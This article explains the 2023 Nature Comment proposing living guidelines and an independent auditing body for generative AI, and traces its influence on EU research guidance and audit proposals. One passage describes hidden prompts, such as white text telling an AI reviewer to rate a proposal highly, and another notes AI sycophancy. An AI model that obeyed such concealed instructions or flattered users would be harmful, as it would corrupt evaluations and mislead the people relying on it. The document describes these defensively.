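# The 2023 Nature Comment "Living guidelines for generative AI" and its proposal for an independent scientific auditing body

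## What did the Comment propose, and how did it come about?

*Living guidelines for generative AI* is an opinion article by five researchers, published in Nature in the issue of 26 October 2023 (volume 622, pages 693–696). Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt, the instruction that a user types in. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The article proposes guidelines for people who use these systems in research and for the companies that build them. It also calls for a new, independent scientific body to test and certify generative AI before the technology harms science and public trust. The one-sentence abstract covers only this second proposal.

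"Living guidelines for generative AI" is a Comment, Nature's term for an article that presents an argument rather than the results of a study. Its guidelines are supported by the reasons given for them and by the people who agreed to them, not by an experiment.

Claudi Bockting, the first author, is a clinical psychologist at the University of Amsterdam who studies depression and how to prevent relapse. Eva van Dis is also a psychologist. Robert van Rooij and Willem Zuidema are at the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, where van Rooij works on logic and the philosophy of language and Zuidema on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Johan Bollen is an informatics researcher at Indiana University. Bockting's clinical background may explain some of the proposal. According to the *AI & SOCIETY* page of Bockting's website, Bockting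 said in a February 2024 interview about chatbots as psychologists that such applications should reach the market only after scientific tests. People expect such tests of a new drug, and the Comment applies much the same standard to software.

The account of the guidelines below rests on the Comment's abstract, the organisers' own pages and other writers' descriptions.

### Living guidelines, audits and certificates

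"Living guidelines" is a term from medicine. The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* defines them as guidelines whose makers can update a single recommendation as soon as relevant new evidence appears or shortly afterwards. With an ordinary clinical guideline, doctors may wait years for a committee to revise the whole document. Guidelines for generative AI would need revising for new systems at least as often as for new studies. The review also reports that living guidelines are hard to keep up to date because people still do much of the updating by hand. The European Commission also used the term in its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2024), which came out five months after the Comment.

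An audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of its developer (the company or group that builds and releases it), against stated standards. For example, a standard might allow a chatbot to invent at most 2 of every 100 references it gives. An auditor could have the chatbot produce 1,000 references on topics chosen in advance, look up every one, and find that 35 match no existing publication. That is 3.5 in 100, so the chatbot fails. Certification is the auditor's formal statement, after a pass, that the system meets the standard.

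The body that Bockting and colleagues proposed would test AI systems itself. Singapore's AI Verify programme instead gives organisations toolkits to test their own systems and show that they follow voluntary principles, according to *Regulating genome language models*, a paper on AI models that learn from DNA sequences. The paper says a certificate has force where losing it or publicly failing an audit does the developer tangible harm, such as damage to its reputation or loss of access to a market. It also cites evidence that certificates combined with standard labels raise users' trust, particularly when a neutral third party runs the scheme. That is desirable only if the test is good, since a weak test would raise trust in a bad system just as much.

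### From ChatGPT to the summits

The October Comment was the second that these five people published in Nature that year. In February, about two months after ChatGPT's release, van Dis, Bollen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT: five priorities for research*, had set out what they thought science should do about such tools. The Publication Plan's *ChatGPT* (2023), a summary for people who work in medical publishing, gives the five:

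- Experts should go on checking what the systems produce. Errors, bias and plagiarism can get in when relevant articles are missing from the training data, or when a system does not distinguish a credible source from a poor one.
- Authors and journals should disclose their use of AI.
- Funders should invest in non-profit, open-source AI under democratic control, with public training data, and publishers should open their archives to it.
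- Scientists should use the opportunities, such as faster literature searches, and weigh them against a loss of skill and autonomy.
- An international forum should debate the matter continuously, and a summit should start it off.

The authors thought generative AI might speed up innovation and make science fairer by helping people to write fluently. They also worried that it could lower the quality and transparency of research.

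The five priorities in that summary do not include an auditing body. The third priority addresses the same problem, that outsiders cannot see how the systems work, by making the training data public so that anyone can inspect them. In October, "Living guidelines for generative AI" instead proposed that developers open their systems to one independent organisation. This would let the public see less, but companies that guard their data as trade secrets would probably agree to it more readily, because an auditor can promise confidentiality.

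The summit proposed under the fifth priority took place within two months. Van Dis and colleagues had suggested inviting scientists, technology companies, research funders, science academies, publishers, non-governmental organisations and specialists in privacy and law. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study hosted two meetings, in April and June 2023. The institute's announcement of the April meeting, *Summit on responsible AI for science (on-site)*, names three organisations: UNESCO's science-ethics committee, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the World Economic Forum. Its *Responsible use of generative AI for science and society* (2024), which announced a third summit in Paris in May 2024, describes the participants in the first two more broadly, as stakeholders and representatives from research, publishing, technology and ethics.

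In its April announcement, the institute gave GPT-4 as its example of the tools the summit met to discuss. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after the February Comment had come out, and this timing is a small argument for living guidelines.

According to Bockting's website, the guidelines are based on the discussions at these summits. The organisers report that those present reached consensus on the guidelines and agreed that an auditing body was needed. The attendees were invited by people who had already argued in print for rules of this kind. Their agreement is good evidence that informed people from several fields found the proposal sensible, but much weaker evidence that developers or working scientists in general would accept it. Sending a representative also did not mean that an organisation endorsed the outcome.

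### The guidelines by audience

The guidelines rest on three principles, which the University of Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Study lists as accountability, transparency and independent oversight. Accountability means that a person answers for the work, whatever tool helped to produce it. Knöchel, Schweizer and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *Core principles of responsible generative AI usage in research*, an expert consensus separate from the Comment: an AI system makes no conscious decisions, and nobody can sanction it for an error. Transparency means that people disclose when and how they used generative AI, and that developers disclose how they built it. Independent oversight means that somebody other than the developer checks the system. A researcher can follow the first two principles without outside help, but independent oversight needs an institution.

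The most detailed public description of the individual guidelines is a thirteen-item checklist that a reader of the Comment wrote and posted online. Because it is a paraphrase, its exact wording is not reliable on fine points. It is aimed at the same groups as the guidelines in Mainzer (2024), *Digital Sovereignty with "Living Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI"*, a paper for a German computer science conference. Mainzer describes guidelines for scientists, reviewers, journals and scientific organisations that work with chatbots, and mentions the developers in connection with the auditing body.

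Researchers, reviewers and editors have the longest list of duties. A human must oversee the final output, because AI-generated content may be false or impossible to trace to its source. The checklist applies this rule to interpreting data, writing manuscripts, reviewing papers, finding gaps in existing research and forming hypotheses, but it doesn't forbid using chatbots for these steps. Researchers should also state which tasks they used generative AI for, and name the tool and its version. They should preregister their prompts by depositing them in a dated archive before the work begins, and publish the tool's input and output with the paper. If a result relies heavily on one tool, they should consider repeating it with another.

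Some of these duties take much more work than others. Naming a tool takes one sentence, but preregistering prompts is awkward because each question to a chatbot usually depends on its previous answer. Knöchel and colleagues concede that a complete record may be cumbersome, partly for this reason and partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. They suggest that some uses, such as copy-editing, might not need detailed reporting. The checklist makes no such exception, so on a strict reading, a researcher who uses a chatbot to correct punctuation must disclose as much as one who uses it to interpret data.

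Under the guidelines, journals should ask reviewers how far they relied on generative AI, and should disclose when they use it themselves to select manuscripts or run peer review.

The central rule for research funders is that people must assess proposals, even if generative AI is also used. Funders should also disclose how they use the technology in evaluation. A last item, which fits funders and universities best, is that research integrity policies should comply with the living guidelines. This may matter more than it looks because, although an opinion article binds nobody, a university that copies its rules into an integrity policy can discipline researchers who break them.

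### The developers' part

The checklist has three items for developers, and all three run through the auditing body.

Before a system's public launch, the developer would give the auditing body all the relevant details of its training data, the material it learned from, and its algorithms, the procedures by which it learned and produces answers. Without these details, an auditor can only question the finished system and mark its answers. Such a test can show that a chatbot summarises research on a drug badly, but not whether important trials were missing from its training data, which is one of the causes of error that van Dis and colleagues had pointed to in February. The auditor also can't tell whether the training data included the test questions, in which case a high score may show little more than memory.

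After launch, the developer would keep telling the auditing body about updates, adaptations and changes to the algorithms. A certificate describes the system that the auditor examined, and developers keep changing their systems. Knöchel and colleagues note that a change may not show in the model's version number, so they advise researchers to record the date of use too. A user may have no way to notice such a change, but the developer knows about it and can report it.

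Users could report biased or inaccurate content through a portal, and the auditing body would have full access to the reports. This would catch failures that no auditor thought to test for. People report only the errors they notice, though, and a false statement in fluent prose is easy to overlook.

Mainzer, who is otherwise sympathetic, warns that Europe should regulate cautiously so that it doesn't stifle its capacity for innovation and fall behind its competitors. This objection hardly applies to the guidelines for researchers and journals, which would cost a company nothing. It applies to the guidelines for developers, but its force depends on whether they would need a certificate before releasing a system, which the checklist leaves open. A developer that only had to hand over its details before launch could release the system the next day, whereas a certificate requirement would give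 the auditing body a veto over new products. The abstract's call to test and certify sounds closer to such a requirement, though it does not make certification a condition of release.

### A literature review under the guidelines

A psychologist who wants to know whether a certain therapy prevents relapse in depression might use a chatbot to search and summarise the existing studies. The European Commission's guidelines give literature review as an example of a task where generative AI could have a substantial impact.

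Before starting, the psychologist deposits the prompts in a public archive, with the name and version of the chatbot. A sensible researcher would also log the follow-up questions that come up along the way and publish the log later.

The chatbot returns a summary and sixty references. The psychologist now has to look up each reference, because chatbots can invent them. According to The Publication Plan, when Curtis Kendrick used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation on racism in academic libraries, the answers were credible and clearly written, but the references were either incomplete or pointed to works that did not exist. If four of the sixty turn out to be invented, the psychologist deletes them, reads the real studies and decides what they show. If the review depends heavily on the search, the psychologist runs it again with a different company's chatbot. The second search may find, say,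 nine trials that the first one missed. If it finds the same trials, that offers some reassurance, though less than it may seem to, because two chatbots that learned from much the same text can miss the same things.

The psychologist states in the finished paper what the chatbot did, and publishes the prompts and answers online with it. The journal asks the reviewers how much they relied on generative AI to judge the paper, and tells authors if its editors used any to screen submissions. If the psychologist then uses the review to support an application for funding for a new trial, the funder may use generative AI to help sort the applications, as long as it discloses this and people also assess the proposal.

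As required, the developer gave the auditing body the details of the system before launch and has reported every change since. The psychologist sends the four invented references to the portal. The auditing body can learn little from that report alone, but if two hundred similar ones arrive in the same month, it can compare them with the developer's record of changes, see that an update went out just before, and test the new version for invented references. Neither the psychologist nor the journal could do this, because they can't see the other complaints or the record of changes.

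### Open questions about the auditing body

The available descriptions of the proposal establish what the auditing body would do. They contain very little about what it would be.

The descriptions do not settle who would fund the body or who would work there. Money from developers would make it dependent on the companies it examines, while money from governments or research funders would have to last for as long as developers kept releasing new versions. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), fair auditing depends on the auditors' independence, autonomy, accountability and competence. Independence and competence are hard to combine in practice, because many of the people who know most about large AI systems work for the companies that build them, or used to.

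The same paper argues that regulation should empower auditors to obtain proprietary information about a system's data and model, and that auditors need the means to communicate their findings to the public. The guidelines for developers depend on auditors having the power to obtain this information. Journals can refuse papers and funders can refuse grants, but scientists cannot make a company share its training data without a law or a contract.

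Somebody also has to set the pass mark, such as the limit of 2 in 100 in the example of the invented references, and decide whether a system that rarely invents references but often gives biased summaries passes or fails. The authors seem to have left this open on purpose. According to Mainzer, they invited developers, researchers, reviewers, editors, publishers and research organisations to comment on the criteria for the auditing body.

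## How far were the guidelines adopted?

The rules for researchers and funders needed no new institution, so existing ones could adopt them straight away. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Responsible use of AI*, the organisers' page for a meeting on chatbots and mental health on 13 April 2026, describes the guidelines as "largely adopted by the European Commission" but gives no evidence. The claim could mean that the Commission's rules mostly match the Comment's, which is partly true, or that the Commission took its rules from the Comment, which is harder to show.

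### The credit to the Amsterdam group

The European Commission issued its guidelines in March 2024 through the European Research Area Forum, where it works with national governments and research bodies. They are non-binding recommendations for researchers, research organisations and research funders.

A background chapter credits specialists hosted by the Amsterdam institute with identifying the Comment's three principles and proposing living guidelines based on them, with a footnote citing the Comment. The Comment also appears in a list of twenty "guidelines analysed", alongside guidance from Harvard, the publisher Elsevier and the DFG, Germany's main research funder.

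The Commission based its guidelines on four principles (reliability, honesty, respect and accountability) from the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, published by ALLEA, the federation of academies. It treats the other frameworks, including the Amsterdam one, as material that could enrich the code. It says it used the principles of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, in developing the guidelines, but it does not say this of the Amsterdam group, whose proposals it only describes.

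Some details hint that the Commission borrowed more directly from the Comment. The Commission's examples of substantial AI use include interpreting data, identifying research gaps and developing hypotheses. The same three appear in the same order in the Comment's reader's checklist, among the steps that need human oversight. Both texts cite open science as the reason to publish prompts and outputs, and both titles contain the phrase "living guidelines". But this is weak evidence, because these are ordinary stages of research, the open-science argument is common, and the phrase came from medicine. The Commission would probably have told researchers to take responsibility for their work and disclose their tools even if the Comment had never appeared.

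### Comparing the rules

The middle column below follows the reader's checklist.

| Subject | The Comment | The Commission, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | A human oversees the final output | Researchers answer for all output, and an AI system cannot be an author |
| Disclosure | Researchers state the tasks, the tool and its version | Researchers report tools they used substantially; name, version and date are suggested details |
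| Prompts and outputs | Researchers preregister prompts, then publish input and output | Researchers share input and output where relevant, with no preregistration |
| Replication | Researchers consider repeating a result with another tool if it relies heavily on one | Researchers aim for reproducible results and discuss the tool's limitations |
| Peer review | Journals ask reviewers how far they relied on AI | Reviewers refrain from substantial use |
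| Funding proposals | People must assess proposals, but AI may help; funders disclose its use | Evaluators avoid AI for judging scientific content; funders are open about other uses |
| Developers | They give an auditing body details of their systems and report changes | No duties |

Six of the checklist's thirteen items have a close counterpart in the Commission's text: human responsibility, disclosure of use, naming the tool, human assessment of proposals, disclosure by funders, and bringing research integrity policies into line with the guidelines. The items on prompts, replication and reviewers have a looser or different counterpart. The three items for developers have none, and neither does the item under which journals disclose their own use of AI. "Largely adopted" is therefore a fair description of the rules for researchers and funders, if that means the texts agree. It doesn't fit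 the proposal as a whole, because the organisers describe their guidelines as covering both the deployment and the development of AI in science, and the Commission's text has no rules for development.

The Commission's disclosure rule is more lenient than the checklist's, and probably more practical. The checklist makes no exception for minor uses, whereas the Commission exempts basic help with writing and requires disclosure only for substantial uses. Researchers still have to judge the cases in between, such as when a chatbot rewrites a whole discussion section and changes its emphasis.

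On peer review, the Commission's guidance is stricter than the checklist. The checklist allows reviewers to use a chatbot if they tell the journal. The Commission asks them not to use one substantially, though they may use one to search for background information. It warns that the system's errors and biases could lead to unfair judgments, and that uploading a manuscript could expose unpublished work. Disclosure partly addresses the first concern, because an editor who knows that a chatbot helped can give the review less weight. It doesn't address the second, because the manuscript is already on a company's server by the time the reviewer fills in the form.

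The Commission also covers matters missing from the checklist, mainly privacy, copyright and training. It recommends that research organisations run their own AI tools where possible, or use tools controlled by trusted partners. This addresses one reason to distrust developers, the fear of what they do with researchers' data, but not the problem the auditing body was meant to solve, because a university can host a model on its own servers without knowing what the developer trained it on.

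One recommendation comes close to the missing provision for independent auditing. Under it, funders choosing an AI tool should consider how well the tool meets standards of quality, transparency and data protection. A funder can read a privacy policy but has few ways of checking quality or transparency itself, so a certificate from an independent auditor would be useful.

### Later editions

The Commission has revised its guidelines three times, and on several points it has moved further from the Comment.

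The European Commission's April 2025 edition, which was current when the organisers made their claim, keeps the credit and the citation. It adds that generative AI "cannot take a role" in funders' assessment of the scientific content of projects, whereas a footnote in 2024 said that funders should avoid such use. The checklist requires only that people take part in the assessment. The new edition also warns of invented citations and sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with the user, and recommends that researchers weigh the environmental cost of their tools.

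The third edition came out on 8 May 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines on responsible use* (2026). In *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*, the European Commission calls the revision targeted and technical, but some of the changes matter. The Commission now counts a reviewer's use of AI as substantial if the system drafts the report or explains a paper's main elements, though reviewers may still use one to clarify an isolated concept. Researchers should follow the disclosure rules of their journal or discipline, and the advice to give the tool's version and share prompts has moved from the main text to a footnote. The credit to the Amsterdam group is unchanged.

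The May 2026 edition also covers hidden prompts, which are instructions to an AI system that an applicant conceals from human readers of a document. For example, white text on a white page could tell any AI system to rate the proposal highly. Funders should prohibit this and build safeguards into their IT systems. The problem also affects the Comment's approach, because even if people must take part in an AI-assisted assessment, a hidden prompt can still distort the summary or ranking they start from.

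On 16 October 2026 the European Commission published a fourth edition of its guidelines on generative AI in research. The Commission calls it the most comprehensive update so far in its announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026). The new edition gives more detailed advice on peer review and the evaluation of proposals, and adds guidance on agentic AI, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. The Commission presents the recommendations as current expectations of good research applied to AI, not as new requirements.

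The table of contents no longer includes "Other frameworks of principles", the section that credited the Amsterdam group, though it has an entry for a list of guidelines analysed. The restructuring may have moved or removed the credit. A passage on the guidelines' origins mentions the European Research Area Forum but not the group.

### Universities and scholars

Universities have in turn built on the Commission's text. The University of York's *Responsible AI Use in Research* aligns its policy with the Commission's principles and with those of the Russell Group, an association of British universities. Ireland's South East Technological University bases its *Core principles* on the Commission's guidelines and repeats their definitions of reliability and honesty, which come from the ALLEA code. If the Comment's ideas are reaching researchers this way, the principle of independent oversight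 is not among them, and the group is mostly not named.

Mainzer's 2024 conference paper describes both halves of the proposal and raises the worry about European innovation. An article by Knöchel and colleagues addresses the same problem, but does not include the Comment among its fifteen references, though a supplement compares existing guidance. The team questioned 16 experts in AI, social science, law, ethics and scientific publishing using a Delphi procedure, in which a panel typically answers in several rounds and sees a summary of everyone's views in between. They registered their methods in advance and published the anonymised data.

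The panel agreed on eight principles: following regulations, data security, quality control, originality, bias mitigation, accountability, transparency and attention to broader impact. Accountability and transparency are also among the Comment's three principles. The Comment's third, independent oversight, is not among the panel's eight, perhaps because the panel was writing for researchers, who cannot provide it. The panel had only sixteen members, but anyone can inspect how they reached agreement, so their agreement is better evidence of consensus than the organisers' report that the participants in two summits agreed.

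Knöchel and colleagues also responded differently to the speed of change. Living guidelines are revised as AI develops, whereas the Delphi panel sought principles general enough to hold whatever the next model can do. The panel added a checklist to help researchers apply them. Researchers answer yes to each question or explain why not, and can link the completed form in a paper. The two approaches are compatible. In its October 2026 edition, the Commission holds that AI does not change the principles of responsible research, while revising the advice that follows from them.

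### Do guidelines change what researchers do?

A common objection to AI guidelines is that they multiply without changing practice, and it applies to both the Comment and the Commission. One version, known as the "Triple-Too" problem, is that there are too many initiatives, the principles are too abstract to apply, and risks get too much attention compared with benefits.

The Commission agreed with the first part of this in 2024, when it gave the proliferation of guidelines as its reason for writing a common set. More guidelines have appeared since. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) sets rules for people who review proposals for the European Research Council, an EU funder. Reviewers may not use an AI summary to avoid reading a proposal in full, even if the AI runs on their own computer. They may let a secure local tool expand their bullet points into paragraphs,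 provided it adds no new judgments. Six weeks later the Commission classed drafting a review as substantial use, so it may be unclear to reviewers which EU document to follow when they want AI to expand their bullet points.

In *Research Integrity in the Era of Generative AI*, Ogunniye and Hana argue that guidelines are necessary but not sufficient, and that some may be redundant by the time their writers finish them. They want training for researchers, and tools that let publishers and funders check AI-generated content. They do not cite the Comment, and neither proposal is a response to it.

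In one of their teaching cases, a doctoral student drafts a paper with ChatGPT and discloses this, naming the model and where the material appears. The supervisor checks the output for bias and invented content. The journal allows such use but rejects the paper because ChatGPT had reproduced passages from an earlier article by one of the reviewers. The student and supervisor had followed the main rules on disclosure and human oversight, but they also needed a way to detect copied text, which a duty to disclose does not provide.

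Evidence from practice is patchy, but it suggests that researchers under-disclose their use of AI. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (2026) links this to stigma and fear. That fear may be justified. In 2025 the Commission cited a study by Li and colleagues (2024) as evidence that readers may rate a text lower in quality when its author discloses AI assistance, and it urged institutions to protect people who disclose it. The council and its partners are now consulting on a common format for disclosure in research articles. A paper for the second round, which ran from July to October 2026, compares such standards to traffic rules (International Science Council, 2026). Nearly three years after the Comment, the open questions still included what to disclose, where and in how much detail.

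According to Library Learning Space (2026), the publisher Frontiers found that most peer reviewers now use AI. That use may include polishing a sentence, so the finding does not show that most reviewers break the Commission's rule, but it does make a rule of abstention harder to sustain. If many reviewers ignore the rule, they have a reason to hide their use of AI, and editors learn less than they would under the Comment's rule of disclosure.

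The usual reply is that living guidelines can be updated. This answers Ogunniye and Hana's worry about redundancy reasonably well, because the Commission has added advice on hidden prompts and AI agents as they became relevant, though often with a delay. For example, the October 2026 edition that introduced advice on agents also mentions mathematical problems that agents had already helped to solve. Updating is a weaker answer to the complaint about practice, since a researcher who hides AI use for fear of a worse review will not stop because a new edition has come out. Frequent revision also creates work for universities, because each one that built a policy on an earlier edition has to check whether it still fits.

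Without records, it is also hard to tell whether anyone follows the rules. Two weeks after the fourth edition appeared, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026) asked the Commission for more accountability and transparency about AI use by the external experts who evaluate projects for EU funds. Since 2024, the Commission had been advising other funders to be open about such use.

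## Was the auditing body set up, and what would it need to work?

Apparently no one has set up the auditing body. Searches up to December 2026 found no sign of it, and the last known step towards it was an invitation-only summit in Paris on 29 May 2024, seven months after the Comment.

The Paris Institute for Advanced Study organised the summit with its Amsterdam counterpart and UBIAS, a worldwide network of such institutes, at a time when several initiatives to regulate generative AI were taking shape. According to the Paris institute's announcement, participants would identify the main priorities for safeguarding responsible use of the technology and "envisage the next steps towards establishing an independent auditing body". The organisers expected selected scholars to attend, along with experts from the OECD, UNESCO, the International Science Council and the European Commission.

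All of this dates from before the summit, so it describes only plans. Searches found no published outcome. An auditing body that had started work would probably have left some trace, because developers would have to send it their details and users would have to know where to report errors. The closed meeting could still have led to private talks that nobody reported.

In April 2026 UvA's IAS hosted three of the five authors at an afternoon event on chatbots and mental health. Bockting spoke about the chatbots' potential and challenges worldwide, van Dis about the difficulty of studying their effects, and Bollen about how they might affect the thoughts, feelings and behaviour that shape mental health. The announcement proposes to safeguard public mental health through policy, science and citizen science, and does not mention an auditing body. This omission is weak evidence that the organisers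 have dropped the idea, though the event would have been a natural place to raise it, since Bockting had argued two years earlier that therapy chatbots should pass scientific tests before they reach the market.

Anyone who founded such a body would need to secure access to the AI systems, agreed standards, independence, and a way to ensure that failed audits have consequences.

### Access to models and training data

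How much an auditor needs to see depends on what the audit covers. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, divide the work into three layers:

- A governance audit examines the developer, including its procedures, its records of how it built a model, and who in the company answers for failures.
- A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before release. It covers how well the model performs, how easily someone could extract private training data from it, and how it copes with unexpected inputs.
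- An application audit examines a product built on the model, both its intended purpose and its effects on users.

Suppose a company builds a mental health chatbot on another company's model. The governance auditor might ask who at the model's developer acts on reports of dangerous advice. The model auditor might measure how often the model gives false information about medication. The application auditor would test the chatbot itself, for example whether it directs a suicidal user to a crisis line, and would keep checking it after launch. If the model audit shows that the model is unreliable about drug doses, the application auditor can check whether the chatbot's makers have dealt with that. Records of the chatbot's failures go back to the model's developer.

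An application auditor usually needs little more access than an ordinary software customer has. A model auditor needs the model and its training data, and a governance auditor also needs access to internal documents, premises and staff. According to the reader's checklist, developers would have to provide details of their training data and algorithms under the Comment's proposal, which would give a model auditor part of what it needs. The reports of updates and the user portal would provide some of the information an application auditor collects after launch. The checklist does not cover how the company is run.

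An example from face recognition suggests that this gap matters. A study found that commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and the providers quickly improved them after the findings were published. Mökander and colleagues infer that the main problem was poor risk management, since a technical limit would have taken longer to fix.

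Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing applications is not enough, even though whether a model does harm depends on its use. Some risks, such as those from the choice of training data, arise earlier, and in their view the developer is best placed to deal with them. This seems right for the Comment's purposes. An audit regime for applications alone might entirely miss a psychologist who uses a general chatbot to search the literature, because the chatbot is not a specialised application.

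Developers object instead that outsiders could leak their trade secrets. The usual reply is that companies already open their books to financial auditors. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that auditors work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, and that these agreements be public so that readers of an audit know what the auditors may not disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises.

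Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of the most capable AI systems still rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access typically do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason for caution about its recommendations, but less so about its description of how little access auditors get, because that description reflects poorly on the auditing field.

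### Standards that keep up

A certificate has to be based on a standard, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), reports that AI auditing has no universally accepted standards. IPIE, a science organisation based in Switzerland, had a panel spend nine months working out what makes an audit trustworthy. According to IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), the panel's 16 members came from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, and they found that current audits rarely involve independent auditors or provide sufficient evidence.

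The resulting framework requires independent and qualified auditors, full access to models and data, attention to global effects, and public findings. It covers the whole supply chain, back to the mining of rare-earth minerals. Its requirements apply more to auditors than to AI systems. An auditing body could use them to design its procedures, but it would still have to decide how many invented references to allow.

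Manheim and colleagues go further and argue that issuing fixed standards does harm, because the standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, a program that chained together several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that models that only produced text couldn't do this, so no internal audit had tested for it.

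Fixed limits also encourage developers to do no more than meet them. If the standard allows 2 invented references in 100, a developer has little reason to pay to reduce that to 1. A newer chatbot that cites only real papers but misreports their findings would also meet the standard.

Manheim and colleagues therefore propose an audit standards board, a permanent body that would keep revising the methods and standards that auditors use. The idea is close to living guidelines, applied to audits. The board would follow the example of accounting, where a standards board issues guidance whenever a new kind of question comes up. It would combine broad principles, such as openness about training data, with some minimum rules, and would interpret both for particular cases. Frequent changes could confuse auditors and developers, but the board would have the authority to declare old standards obsolete,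 which nobody has at present.

Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with set benchmarks, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what might go wrong. They think no set of benchmarks can cover most of the harms that a general-purpose model might do, so they favour risk audits for developers and models, and compliance audits for applications. They also keep certification separate from auditing, because certification needs its own predefined standards and institutions to protect its integrity. If they are right, the Comment's auditing body could sensibly certify a chatbot for a defined task, such as searching medical literature, but no audit could establish enough to justify a general certificate.

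A critic could still object that people will never agree on what to measure. For example, fairness has several statistical definitions, and a system often can't satisfy them all at once. Mökander and colleagues accept this and claim only that audits make such choices visible. That is a good defence of audits but a weaker one of certificates, because readers can't tell which definition a system met unless the certificate names it.

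Audit results also need to expire, because Brundage and colleagues warn that they can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under the Comment's proposal, developers would report updates, and those reports could trigger the lapse.

### Independence from developers and governments

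Mökander and colleagues list five kinds of organisation that could conduct audits, but do not choose between them: private firms that the developer chooses and pays, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations. Private firms compete for business, so they have a reason to keep up with the technology, but they depend on good relations with the companies they audit. The body proposed in the Comment would most naturally be a non-profit or an international organisation, which would avoid that conflict of interest but would need funding from grants, donations or member states.

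Brundage and colleagues prefer a range of private auditors, some of them non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise and speed. To protect independence, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

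People disagree about whether there should be one auditing body or many. With a single body, as the Comment proposes, developers cannot turn to a more lenient auditor. But if that body is slow, short of money or too close to the industry, no other auditor can make up for it. It would also need to know how companies work to audit governance, and have advanced technical skills to audit models. Mökander and colleagues doubt that one organisation would have all the skills required. As a compromise, the scientific body could set standards and check other auditors' work. This would be cheaper, but it would leave the testing, which was central to the Comment's proposal, to others.

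Manheim and colleagues concede that a standards board would not by itself stop the industry from capturing it, but they argue that open proceedings would at least make progress, or the lack of it, visible. They also want developers to take an active part, because companies comply grudgingly with rules they had no say in. It is hard to see how a board could give developers that much influence and remain as independent as the paper proposes, and the comparison with accounting doesn't settle this.

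### Power to act on a failed audit

An audit can succeed even when the system does badly. Manheim and colleagues compare it to a financial audit that finds a company insolvent. The auditor has done the job, and others decide what follows. They add that auditors should report failures even if the developer has already fixed them. If a chatbot invents 3.5% of its references, and its developer retrains it during the audit until it invents only 1%, the report should give both figures. Otherwise the audit serves as quality control for the developer, and the public never learns that the developer was ready to release the worse version.

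Under Mökander and colleagues' scheme, the developer remains responsible for acting on a governance audit's recommendations, and the chapter leaves open how anyone would enforce the results. Scientists could create some pressure without a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and universities and research funders could do the same. The pressure on a large developer would depend on how much of its income comes from these institutions, which is probably not a lot for a general-purpose chatbot.

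Legal power is also dangerous without clear criteria for using it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, and lifted the order after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise this as executive discretion without any statutory process. Published standards and independent evidence are at least as necessary for a government with this power as enforcement power is for a scientific body.

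### What exists instead

| Body | Who runs it | What it may see | Can it certify or block a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Comment's auditing body (proposed) | Independent scientists, with the funder unsettled | Details of training data and algorithms, updates, user reports | Certify, yes; block, unsettled |
| Strategic Council (proposed) | US National Academies | No special access | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | What developers agreed to show it, when it began | No power to do so when it began |
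| UN scientific panel | Experts whom member states appoint | No special access described | No |
| EU scientific panel | Experts whom the European Commission appoints | Models, if the Commission names members as evaluators | No, but it can alert the AI Office |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Documents, models and source code | It can restrict or remove a model, but its powers do not include certification |

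*Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI* (Blau, Cerf and colleagues, 2024), a PNAS editorial published eight days before the Paris summit, makes the proposal closest in subject to the Comment's. It does not cite the Comment. It calls on the US National Academies to set up a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science, which would study how scientists use AI and issue regularly updated guidance. The editorial also asks developers to publish details of their models and training data, and to archive old models so that other researchers can repeat studies, but it does not assign anyone to check that they do. Three authors worked at Google or Microsoft and another was a director of Google's parent company. They disclosed these ties, which would matter more for an auditor than for a council that only gives advice.

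A search found no sign that the proposed auditing body exists. The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science* covers similar ground, including reproducibility, authorship and peer review, and was still being formed in September 2026. It will hold public sessions and publish issue papers, but its task does not include testing AI systems.

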